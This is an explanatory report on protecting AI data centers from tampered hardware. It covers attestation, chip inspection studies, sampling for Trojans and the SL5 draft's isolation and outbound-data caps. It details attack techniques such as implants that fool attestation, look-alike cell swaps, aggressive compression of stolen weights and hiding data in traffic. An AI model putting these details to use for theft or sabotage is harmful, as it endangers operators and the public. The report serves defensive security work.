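Each new value depends on all the earlier ones, so malicious code can't simply erase the record that it ran. Once the server has started, the verifier sends a random number. The TPM signs that number together with the final value, and the verifier checks whether the final value matches the one for approved firmware.

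The verifier therefore needs to know what approved firmware looks like. Seagate gave the values for its firmware directly to Diamond and colleagues, but a normal buyer needs the manufacturer to publish them for every firmware version. The Trusted Computing Group has defined a signed file for this purpose, which Diamond and colleagues mention only as a future addition because it depends on manufacturers' support.

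The process also needs a trustworthy starting point, called the root of trust, because no earlier code measures the first piece of code. If an attacker can alter the root of trust, every later measurement may be false. The Supermicro BMC flaws that Binarly reported in 2025 show that this risk is real.

Attestation can cover network devices as well as servers. IETF (2024) describes a procedure for devices that contain a TPM or equivalent hardware, which could help an operator check its switches.

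#### AI accelerators

Nvidia's H100 and later data center GPUs also have their own private keys and can sign reports about their firmware. But Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that commercial accelerators still fell short of SL5's requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, code verification and protection of the GPU's memory depend partly on the server's main processor running in a protected mode. The manufacturers' security claims also exclude physical attacks, which matters when someone may have handled the accelerator in transit.

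Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. The tests should confirm that the accelerator produces valid attestation reports, rejects unsigned firmware and stops the rest of the server from reading its memory. If a feature is missing, the buyer may have to wait years for a new chip, so AI companies need to ask for these features while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

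### Caliptra and the Open Compute Project

In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into processors, accelerators and other chips. Outside experts can examine the published design for flaws and backdoors, which they usually can't do with a manufacturer's private design. But they can't easily confirm that the circuits in a finished chip match the published design.

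The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data center equipment, started a firmware review program called S.A.F.E. in 2023. A manufacturer has an approved outside company review a device's hardware and firmware, and a public report describes the results. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that these reviews had no fixed pass-or-fail criteria. Buyers could learn that a competent review was done, but had to decide for themselves which security features the device should have.

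In January 2026 OCP added a set of requirements called S.O.L.I.D. Among other things, a device must reject attempts to install older, vulnerable firmware. A root of trust must measure the firmware and report the result through a standard protocol, SPDM. Servers need a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra. If a device fails a requirement, the reviewer can explain why it is still secure, so a device with a report doesn't necessarily meet every requirement.

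These requirements probably had little influence on the AI servers installed in 2025 and 2026. S.O.L.I.D. appeared only at the start of 2026, and a chip's security features take years to develop. Semiconductor Engineering describes the two programs as "positioned to become the default baseline", but this is a prediction, and the article ends by promoting a Keysight review service, so it isn't a neutral source on how quickly the industry will adopt the programs.

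Some servers may have met many of the requirements before OCP published them, and others may contain Caliptra in only one chip, so a buyer has to ask about each model. The buyer should also check that the public review covers the firmware version it will receive, because a later update may contain code that the reviewers never saw.

### When the manufacturer's signature isn't enough

These cryptographic checks show that a device matches what its manufacturer signed. If the manufacturer is dishonest, or an infiltrator altered the design before the factory issued the certificate, the device and the certificate will still match. Crypto AG, for example, could have issued a valid certificate for every rigged machine. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms."

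An attacker could also steal the manufacturer's signing key. In the NIST project, Dell's factory signed the laptop certificates with a hardware security module, a device that protects keys from people who have access to the computers around it. But an attacker who can get the factory's system to sign a false record may not need to steal the key.

Checking signatures can still make tampering harder for a dishonest manufacturer. Suppose it sends malicious firmware to one AI company and clean firmware to everyone else. If it has published a hash for each official version, the malicious firmware won't match. The manufacturer would have to publish another hash, which might attract attention, or send the malicious version to all its customers, any of whom might examine it. These checks won't detect a change to the circuits that leaves the firmware untouched.

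The verification program can list only the components that identify themselves to the server, so it may miss an added part, such as an implant on the wires between the BMC and its firmware memory. Attestation might detect the altered firmware, unless the implant can fool the check the way Hudson and Bosch demonstrated in 2019. Diamond and colleagues left out protections that a customer can't verify electronically, and finding a part that doesn't identify itself usually requires opening the server.

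### Cables, cooling and power equipment

Much less of the other equipment in a data center supports such checks. A passive cable can't sign a cryptographic challenge to prove its identity, and someone making a replacement could copy any serial number stored in it. The buyer has to rely mainly on the supplier, the custody record and the packaging.

The identity stored in an optical transceiver's memory is poor evidence of where the module came from, because sellers of compatible modules commonly program that identity so that another company's switch will accept them. A private key in each module would make the identity much harder to copy, but it wouldn't rule out malicious firmware from the manufacturer.

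The S.O.L.I.D. requirements that Semiconductor Engineering describes cover servers, accelerators, network appliances, network cards and disks. The article lists no specific requirements for transceivers, cooling units or power equipment.

An HBOM could be especially useful for power and cooling equipment, where the brand on the cabinet often reveals little about the electronics inside. For a transformer, it could identify the makers of the monitoring unit and the voltage controller. Nobody has publicly identified those makers for the transformers at Colossus. For an inverter or a UPS, it should list any cellular radio, even one the manufacturer has turned off. An inspector who found a radio could then check whether the manufacturer had declared it.

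CISA wrote its hardware bill of materials (HBOM) framework for information and communications technology, but much of the format would work for a pump controller. Getting the information may be harder, since the company that sells a coolant distribution unit may buy the controller from another firm that doesn't want to name its own suppliers. Data center operators have the most influence before they sign the purchase contract, so they should ask for the HBOM then.

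One advantage with large transformers is that buyers often send engineers to the factory to watch the final tests. The engineers can photograph the control cabinet, record the serial numbers and seal the cabinet before shipping. They won't see inside every component, and the transformer may spend weeks at sea, but the buyer will at least have its own record to compare with what arrives.

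## What can physical inspection find?

Physical inspection can find altered firmware or a part added to a circuit board, if the inspector knows what a clean unit looks like. It is much worse at finding changes inside a chip. Checking a few hundred servers out of thousands will also usually miss a single altered one.

### Scales, cameras and X-rays

The cheapest check is to weigh the equipment. This can work for a transceiver or a cable, where a few grams of extra electronics may exceed the normal variation between units. It doesn't work for an AI server, which can weigh more than 100 kilograms, because the weight of the screws and cables varies between units by more than an implant weighs. An attacker can also offset the added weight by removing material elsewhere.

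A technician can also open a server and compare its boards with photographs of a clean one. This needs little equipment and may reveal an extra component or fresh solder. It will miss an implant under a metal shield or between the layers of the board. *PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) points out that counterfeiters can remove or cover a chip's markings, and that a cloned board can have the same layout as a genuine one.

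Markings are weak evidence of what a part contains, even when nobody has altered them. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a faulty batch of memory cards that were all labelled as the same brand and capacity. When Huang dissolved the plastic with acid, he found that the chips inside varied widely.

X-rays show what is inside a board or a sealed package without destroying it, but the image helps only if somebody knows what should be in it. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) recommends X-raying circuit boards and cites methods for analyzing the images automatically. In 1984, the NSA used X-rays to find Soviet implants in its typewriters. Hezbollah's scanners, however, raised no alarm over its pagers.

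X-rays of the kind used at airports also reveal little about chips. According to Huang, silicon is nearly transparent to them, so the image shows the chip's size and the wires attached to it, but hardly any of its circuits. A more powerful X-ray method can show individual transistors without damaging the chip, but it needs a particle accelerator the size of a building. The chip has to travel there and back, which gives couriers another chance to tamper with it.

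#### Seeing through a chip with infrared light

Huang proposes a much cheaper way to look inside a chip. Silicon lets some infrared light through, and an ordinary digital camera can detect that light if its infrared filter is removed. He photographed the circuits of chips through their backs while they were still attached to a board. A buyer could therefore inspect the same chip that will go into service, while most other methods examine a sample or require sending the chip away.

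Each pixel in his images covers between 1.1 and 1.9 microns. A logic gate made with 28-nanometer technology is about 0.8 microns tall, so the images are sharp enough to count memory blocks and other large structures but not to make out single gates. They wouldn't reveal a Trojan like the one Yang and colleagues built, which needed as little as one extra gate.

Huang would therefore combine the images with a self-test built into the chip. A Trojan could fake the right answers only by adding extra circuits. The more of its internal state the chip has to include in each answer, the larger those circuits must be, until the camera can see them. The chip's designer has to build in the test, and the back of the chip must be exposed. Many large processors come in packages that allow this, though on an AI server a technician would first have to remove the cooling plate.

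### Electrical and power tests

Nearly every chip on a board draws power from a shared network of copper and small components. With the board switched off, Zhu and colleagues measured this network's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) at frequencies from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz. An implant connected to the network for power changes how the impedance varies with frequency.

To decide how much change is suspicious, they first measure how much clean boards differ from one another. If μ is the average difference and σ is the standard deviation, they can flag any board whose difference d from the clean ones is unusually large:

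d > μ + 3σ

Researchers made five clean copies of a hobbyist computer board and five copies with three small malicious circuits. Their test classified all ten correctly. It also distinguished boards on which they had replaced the main chip with a recycled one. The probe costs about $20, but it connects to a laboratory instrument that costs far more.

Five clean boards are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A test that wrongly flagged one clean board in five would still correctly clear all five about a third of the time. The largest boards Zhu and colleagues describe had hundreds of components, while an AI server's board has thousands, in many separate power circuits. An implant in an unmeasured circuit could go undetected. Their method also doesn't cover Trojans inside chips, and it can't distinguish a malicious part from a capacitor that the manufacturer bought from a new supplier.

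Inspectors can also measure how much power a device uses while it performs a fixed task. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, train a neural network on power measurements from clean devices and use it to flag unusual readings. They see this as a quick screening step between basic function tests, which rarely catch tampering, and laboratory examination, which takes days to weeks per device.

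One experiment measured the power consumption of a small microcontroller while it encrypted data, taking 2,000 measurements with clean firmware and 2,000 with altered firmware. One of the four alterations was a hidden command that the test never used. It served as a control, because code that doesn't run can't change the power consumption. A real backdoor would probably also stay inactive until the attacker used it.

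A power test also needs a new baseline for each type of chip, and often for each firmware version. It probably works better on a BMC or a pump controller than on an accelerator, whose normal power use varies by hundreds of watts.

### Reading the firmware and listening for radios

Someone with brief physical access can overwrite firmware without leaving obvious physical evidence, according to *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for devices that connect to the brain. An inspector therefore has to check the firmware itself, most safely by connecting an external reader to the memory chip and comparing the contents with the manufacturer's file. Copying the BMC's firmware through the BMC itself is less safe because it relies on the software under suspicion.

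Reading one memory chip usually takes minutes with inexpensive equipment. But an AI server has many of these chips, and some of its firmware is in memory inside other chips, where an external reader can't reach it. The memory also holds serial numbers and settings that legitimately differ between servers, so the inspector needs to know which parts should match the manufacturer's file. Even a perfect match doesn't rule out an implant that alters the firmware on its way to the BMC, or a backdoor in the manufacturer's file.

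A radio survey looks for transmissions that the equipment shouldn't make, and would suit an inverter or battery suspected of containing a cellular modem. The inspector runs the equipment in a shielded room and records any signals. But a cellular modem normally listens for a base station before it transmits, so it may not transmit in a shielded room unless the inspector simulates a base station. The survey would also miss a radio that switches on only after a certain date, and the cable implant that Granier and colleagues built, which transmits nothing by itself. Opening the cabinet and looking for a modem may be quicker.

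### Taking chips apart: the Puschner study

An inspector usually has to destroy a chip to find a change in its circuits. The most useful public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented in 2023. They compared four real chips with their design files. The chips came from successive generations of technology, labeled by size as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers (nm).

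Designers build a chip's logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits with simple functions, and put inactive filler cells in the gaps. Moos had designed the four chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, he could not alter the finished chips, so he changed the design files instead. This creates the same mismatch between the chips and the files as if a factory had altered the chips.

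He made ten changes per chip at random positions. In six places the chip had a different logic cell from the one in the file, and in four it had a logic cell where the file showed only filler. In total, he changed 40 of about 3.4 million cells.

The inspectors did not know where the changes were or what they looked like. They removed the silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the lowest layer of circuits, then photographed that layer with a scanning electron microscope. The 65 nm chip required 4,225 images. Software joined the images, lined them up with the design file and checked each cell. It looked for vias, the tiny vertical metal connections that appear as bright spots, in places that should have held only filler. It compared every other cell with an example of the same type.

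| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
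| Analysis time | about 2 hours | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |

The inspection found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. It also produced 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a person would have had to look at 367 flagged cells to find seven real changes. Dirt was a common problem, and on that chip a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

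#### A second look at the same images

Puschner and colleagues hoped that cleaner images and better software would catch the remaining changes. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, tested this by analyzing the same images with a new method. They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, averaged over many examples to remove noise, and scored how similar two types were:

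similarity = matching vias ÷ all vias in the two cells

If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the two types look identical.

The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original study had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias. The analysis ran on a laptop and took two to four hours of human work per chip. This is consistent with Chaos Computer Club's *Unlocking Hardware Security*, which says that imaging a chip requires an advanced laboratory but ordinary computers can analyze the images.

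However, Moos had chosen his changes at random, and a skilled attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different things but have identical patterns of vias. They found one such pair at 90 nm, none at 65 nm, one at 40 nm and five at 28 nm. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it.

The researchers then designed an attack on a small processor called Ibex. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the check for administrator privileges always succeed. They didn't manufacture the altered processor, and they acknowledge that the change would become obvious once a program used privileges it shouldn't have. Hiding it better would require a trigger and many more swaps.

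One defense adds little to a chip's area or power use, but the designer has to apply it before manufacturing. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types that make up the look-alike pairs from their 28 nm design, the chip's area grew by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert those cells, but they would no longer resemble anything in the genuine design.

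#### What this means for AI chips

At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image an entire Nvidia H100, an AI accelerator that measures about 814 square millimeters. The H100's much smaller features would also require more detailed images. Several faster microscopes could cut the time to months. But if the software flagged cells as often as it did on the 28 nm chip, it would produce about 245,000 false alarms per billion cells.

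Dorschel and colleagues also expect look-alike cells to become more common as chips shrink, a problem that better microscopes alone would not solve. The average similarity between cells was 0.5 at 28 nm, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older generations. This prediction is reasonable, but the trend is not established because they examined only one 28 nm cell library.

The method also can't reliably find changes to the silicon's dopants. An electron microscope can make them visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult.

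An AI company is therefore unlikely to be able to check its accelerators this way, especially since it doesn't have Nvidia's design files. The method is more realistic for a BMC or a chip that serves as a root of trust, because these are much smaller and often use older technology. Even then, the company would need the manufacturer's help.

### The golden sample problem

Most of these methods compare the equipment with a golden sample, a unit or design file that the inspector trusts to be clean. Puschner and colleagues had an ideal one because a member of their team had designed the chips. A company that buys a server usually has neither the design nor a unit it can prove is clean.

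Zhu and colleagues suggest getting a clean board directly from the manufacturer, or taking one apart to confirm that it is genuine. A board from the manufacturer is a good reference for detecting changes made in transit, but it is useless if the manufacturer or its factory did the tampering, because every unit will have the same change, as with Crypto AG's rigged machines.

A buyer can look for tampering by ordering the same model through several sellers at different times and comparing the units. A difference might mean that someone tampered with a unit along one of the routes, or only that the manufacturer revised the board. If the units all match, they could still all carry the same backdoor.

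Researchers are trying to detect tampering without a golden sample, a unit known to be untampered. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) examines whether electrical tests of circuit boards can work without one, and treats tampering as adding, removing or replacing components in the board's power network. In principle, an inspector could derive the expected measurements from the board's design instead of a physical board, but would then have to trust the design.

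Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, check whether a chip's own radio emissions fall into distinct groups, which might mean that a Trojan has switched on. They tested encryption circuits with four different Trojans and could clearly separate the emissions of active Trojans from those of clean operation. An inspector would not see this difference unless the Trojan was triggered during the inspection.

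The golden sample problem is easiest to solve for firmware, since a manufacturer's published hashes can serve as the reference for every buyer.

### How many servers would a buyer have to test?

Suppose somebody has tampered with a share p of a large number of servers, and a test detects the tampering in an altered server with probability s. If the buyer tests n servers at random, the probability of finding at least one altered server is:

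1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

The chance that a randomly chosen server has been altered and the test detects it is ps. The chance that one test finds nothing is therefore 1 − ps, and the chance that all n tests find nothing is (1 − ps)^n.

| Share altered (p) | Chance that the test catches an altered server (s) | Servers tested (n) | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 percent | 300 | 95 percent |
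| 1 percent | 50 percent | 300 | 78 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 percent | 300 | 3 percent |

If one server in a hundred is altered, a modest sample works well even with a mediocre test, and doubling the sample to 600 would raise the chance of detection from 78 percent back to 95 percent. A sample that small is nearly useless if only one server is altered, because a company with 10,000 servers would have to test 9,500 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

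That rules out destructive tests for this purpose. If each server cost $300,000, destroying even 300 would cost $90 million. Destructive tests make more sense for finding a change that affects a whole product line. If somebody altered the masks for a chip, every copy made with them has the change, so examining one chip thoroughly is more useful than looking quickly at hundreds.

The calculation also assumes that the buyer chooses the servers at random. If the supplier chooses them, it can provide clean ones. The value of s depends on both the test and the attack. If the attacker knows how the buyer inspects its servers and picks a change that the test can't detect, s is zero and a larger sample doesn't help.

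#### False alarms

Testing every server avoids the sampling problem but produces more false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 1 percent of clean servers will flag about 100 out of 10,000. Thummala and colleagues aim for a false alarm rate between 1 and 5 percent, or 100 to 500 servers. If a laboratory needed a week to examine each one, 100 servers would take almost two years.

Nearly all of that work would be spent on harmless servers. Even if one of the 10,000 servers is altered and the test always catches it, each flagged server has only about a 1 percent chance of being that server. Staff who have cleared dozens of harmless servers may stop looking carefully before they reach the altered one.

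A cheap second test can shorten the list. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of clean servers, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, only about one of the 100 clean servers that failed the first test would also fail the second. Two electrical tests may make related mistakes, because a capacitor from a new supplier could set off both. Following an electrical test with a firmware read-out avoids that problem, but the read-out would clear a server that has an implant and intact firmware. An X-ray would be a better second test for an implant.

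## How can a data center limit the harm a tampered part can do?

Certificates and inspections will miss some tampered parts, so a data center also needs a layout in which one bad part can do little harm. To prevent theft, the operator can keep readable weights away from most of the equipment and block any fast route for sending stolen data out. To limit sabotage, the operator can reduce the chance that many parts fail together or that a failure causes lasting damage.

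The SL5 draft standard, version 0.1 of March 2026, describes such a layout in detail. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker at the top of RAND's scale, with expertise years ahead of published research and methods that include supply chain compromise. The standard is mainly intended for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access, so it could accept severe limits on what leaves the building.

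### Keeping the weights encrypted

In the SL5 design, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside an accelerator:

1. The accelerator proves its identity and firmware through attestation.
2. It blocks the server's main processor from reading part of its memory.
3. It decrypts the weights in that part and does the calculation.
4. It encrypts the results before the main processor gets access again.

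Accelerators also encrypt everything they send to each other. If all this worked, a tampered cable, transceiver, switch or BMC would expose only encrypted data.

Commercial accelerators don't work this way yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's protected mode, so a tampered processor or server board could undo the accelerator's protection. Protected modes also have a poor security record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists repeated attacks on SGX, Intel's version from 2015. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

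Physical attacks, which manufacturers' security claims don't cover, can also defeat protected modes. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. On Intel machines, they extracted the processor's attestation keys and showed that an attacker could use them to get around Nvidia's protected mode as well. On AMD machines, they extracted signing keys from a program running in protected mode. Someone with access to a server in a warehouse could add such a device before delivery.

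Even genuine code can leak data if a compromised server runs it in the wrong order. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, in which someone combines permitted operations to extract the weights. To prevent this, the accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences, or the company could allow only larger programs that it has checked as a whole. They list the feasibility of both approaches as an open question.

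None of this helps against a malicious accelerator, because it has the keys to decrypt the model weights and must read them to do its job. The remaining defense is to stop it from sending the weights anywhere.

### Two encryptors from different suppliers

An SL5 network may cover several buildings. Thiergart and colleagues require every link that leaves a building to have at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, a requirement they take from the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". Each device must also have passed a US government validation of how well it protects its keys, at level 3 or higher.

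A data center can encrypt traffic twice, first with an inner device and then with an outer one. A malicious outer device receives only traffic that the inner one has already encrypted. A malicious inner device has access to readable traffic, but the outer one encrypts anything it sends, so an eavesdropper on the line can't read it. The inner device might still signal through the timing or size of packets.

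Encrypting a link with two devices in series, each from a different supplier, makes theft harder but sabotage easier, because an attacker must compromise both devices to steal data but only one to cut the link. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of compromising each supplier, and success with one doesn't affect the other, the chance of compromising both is 1 percent, while the chance of compromising at least one is 19 percent. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to provide backups for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail.

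The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers, so the two devices could still contain the same chip or encryption software. A buyer could use a hardware bill of materials to check for shared chips.

### Isolating the machines that hold the weights

Thiergart and colleagues add smaller zones, called Weight Enclaves, inside the SL5 network, which has no outside connection. Only machines in an enclave may handle a protected model's weights, and they may run only code the company has tested and signed. Each enclave must be in a single building, with no direct network link to another enclave.

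The isolation has to include the management network. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating this network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive class, and tightening access to every BMC. A BMC should be able to reach only the administrators' control server, because if BMCs can also contact each other, one tampered server can attack thousands. The foundation recommends similar care for the storage that holds checkpoints, because each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model.

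### How long would the weights take to leave?

Thiergart and colleagues also put a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Encryption and isolation can fail in ways nobody expects, but a working cap slows theft however the attacker got in. With M the size of the weights in bits, c the factor by which an attacker can compress them, and R the capped rate in bits per second, the theft takes:

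T = M ÷ (c × R)

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second, without compression, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that thieves could compress weights much further than ordinary users do, because they don't need the compressed model to run efficiently and can spend time and money repairing it afterwards. The table uses the two ends of the paper's proposed range, 16 and 100 times.

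| Cap | No compression | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 58 days | 9 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 1.6 years | 93 days |

The evidence for the lower figure comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Brown and colleagues compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, then repaired it with about 0.01 percent of the text used to train the original. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6 percent. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 1.5 bits per parameter and given much less repair training, scored 48.5 percent, compared with the roughly 70 percent its developers report for the original. The case for 100-fold compression rests mainly on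 how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, not on tests of a repaired model.

An attacker also needs enough access to compress the weights. Malware that controls a whole server could compress them, but a Trojan in one accelerator can access only part of the model and would have trouble running a complicated compression program unnoticed. A cautious operator should still plan for at least 16-fold compression, because raising the cap on outbound data later is easier than recovering stolen weights.

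A slow theft also gives defenders time to notice it. If they have a 1 percent chance of catching the attacker each day, the attacker's chance of finishing is:

(1 − 0.01)^T

with T in days. At 100 kilobits per second, the attacker would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the uncompressed terabyte out, but a 56 percent chance if the weights were 16 times smaller.

#### Choosing the cap

The draft gives no figure for the cap, because the right one depends on the model's size and what the company needs to send out. A token of text takes at most about 17 bits, so 10 kilobits per second would carry nearly 600 tokens a second, slightly less than a page. That may be enough for a team of researchers reading results, but it is far too slow for training one model in several buildings, which have to exchange huge updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying these updates between buildings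 on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day, but accept that this may make distributed training impractical.

A company can fit more useful work under the same cap by sending less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or combining results before they leave. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), researchers had a model shorten its answers, then compressed them to about 3 percent of their original size. That would let a company set the cap roughly 30 times lower than for plain text.

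The paper's most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own answer, and a large model inside answers them. On a set of school math problems, the small model then corrected 23 percent of the answers that it had got wrong and a larger model had got right. But it corrected 19 percent when it answered the questions itself, so most of the gain didn't come from the large model.

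A cap on outgoing data is less useful for a company that sells access to its model. Suppose the company sends customers a million tokens per second, or about 17 megabits. An attacker who controlled all of that traffic could take a terabyte of weights in five and a half days, or in eight hours with 16-fold compression. If the company checks that all outgoing data looks like normal answers, the attacker has to hide the weights inside answers. With one hidden bit per token and 1 percent of the customer accounts, the theft would take 25 years, or 1.6 years with compression.

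*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a check that lets a message out only if it matches an incoming request. Tampered hardware then can't start a transfer by itself, although an attacker with a customer account can still send requests. According to the paper, Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic.

#### What gets past a cap

A cap on outgoing data can't protect an encryption key, which is small enough to leak in a fraction of a second. This is especially dangerous for drives that carry model weights between buildings, since a thief who had copied a drive would need only its key to read the weights. A separate key for each drive would limit the loss, but people would still have to guard every drive in transit.

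The cap also has to cover every route by which data could leave. Tampered equipment could send data to an outside receiver by radio or through the power lines. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require a ban on wireless devices, filters on the power supply, and metal-shielded racks for systems that handle protected models. The shielding has to cut radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

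A tampered part can also hide data in the format or timing of permitted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that receives each packet, replaces its optional fields with random values, and sends it on at a new time. This removes data hidden in those ways, but not data hidden in the words of an AI model's answer.

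An attacker could tamper with the device that caps a link's speed. A link built from parts that physically can't run faster than the cap is safer than a faster link limited by software, and it has fewer and simpler components to inspect.

### Limiting sabotage

The cap does nothing against sabotage. Having no outside connection helps somewhat, because an attacker can't send one command to thousands of altered parts, but a timer or a temperature trigger can still set them off without a command.

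Thiergart and colleagues focus on theft. Availability is one of their goals, but their building requirements depend on whether a company also wants protection from sabotage. They do not settle how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several secure areas may share.

#### Mixed suppliers and spares

Backup equipment should come from a different manufacturer than the primary equipment, preferably with a different controller inside. An identical backup protects against random failures, since two cooling units rarely break down on the same day by chance, but if both contain the same malicious firmware, they may stop at once.

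How parts from different suppliers are arranged matters as much as the number of suppliers. Suppose a cluster gets half its optical transceivers from each of two suppliers, and one supplier's modules all fail. A link needs a working module at both ends, so if technicians mixed the modules at random, only a quarter of the links would survive. A server with eight links would have about a 1 in 65,000 chance of keeping them all. If the technicians had given each half of the cluster modules from a different supplier, half the servers would keep every link, and training could continue at a smaller scale.

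Mixing suppliers is less useful against theft. Using two brands of accelerator side by side gives an attacker two supply chains to try, and either could expose the weights its chips handle. Mixing suppliers makes theft harder only when an attacker has to defeat both products, as with the two encryptors.

Buyers also have a limited choice of suppliers for the most valuable parts. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that few companies make AI-specific hardware, which weakens buyers' bargaining position. Thiergart and colleagues ask for several suppliers "where feasible" and other precautions where the market is too small.

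Spares have the same weakness as backups, because a spare from the same batch as the installed part may have the same hidden timer. An operator can buy some spares from another supplier, or at least at another time. A spare large transformer is expensive, but it could save a site from waiting years for a replacement.

#### Power and cooling controls

The controllers for pumps, breakers and batteries need their own network, separate from those of the office and the AI cluster. An operator can still collect their readings through a data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction, so no commands can get in through it. Giving each cooling loop its own controller also prevents one bad controller from stopping all the loops.

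Data centers should also remove vendors' remote access, including any cellular modem in a UPS or coolant distribution unit. Vendors can send technicians instead, though repairs will take longer and some warranties or service contracts may require a connection. The SL5 draft requires a fully vetted employee to accompany every visiting technician in secure areas, and the company to log what the visitor does. Staff should install updates from a file, starting with a few machines, because an update can carry malicious code even if the vendor never connects to the site.

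#### Safety cut-offs

A safety cut-off should work even if the main controller reports a false temperature. It needs its own sensor and a direct connection to the power switch, and it shouldn't accept commands over a network. Some of the best are mechanical devices with no firmware for an attacker to alter, such as a pressure relief valve or a switch that opens when metal expands in the heat.

Safety controllers have to be physically isolated from the main control system's network. In 2017, attackers put malware called Triton into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers were separate from the plant's main control system, but the attackers could reach them over the network. The malware caused a fault that shut down the plant, and investigators found it before it did more harm.

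A tampered sensor could also trigger a cut-off for no reason and stop the site. To guard against this, a data center can use three sensors from different suppliers and cut the power only when at least two detect a problem. A single bad sensor then can't cause a shutdown or prevent one. A cut-off still stops the site, but it can limit the outage to hours when repairs might otherwise have taken months.

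### What the SL5 draft asks of suppliers

Thiergart and colleagues still recommend trying to keep tampered parts out by vetting suppliers, testing sample accelerators, and inspecting critical hardware. Staff should inspect this hardware before its first use and periodically afterward, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Outside developers with access to critical components should be vetted for security, and a company may have to develop a part itself if no supplier is safe enough.

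These controls are much less specific than the encryption rules. Most refer the reader to general NIST guidance and don't give a sample size or a standard for passing a test. The open questions under the heading "Supply Chain Security" are about screening outside data for attacks on AI models, not about hardware. The main hardware question, whether suitable accelerators will exist in time, appears under machine security.

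### When nobody trusts the chips

An AI company can choose a chip maker to trust, but two rival states checking an AI treaty may not agree on one. One proposed check is to repeat parts of a declared training run in a shared data center and see whether the results match. The inspected state would worry that the chips might leak its model, and the inspecting state would worry that they might hide a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves open what would satisfy both states and says it might take years of joint work.

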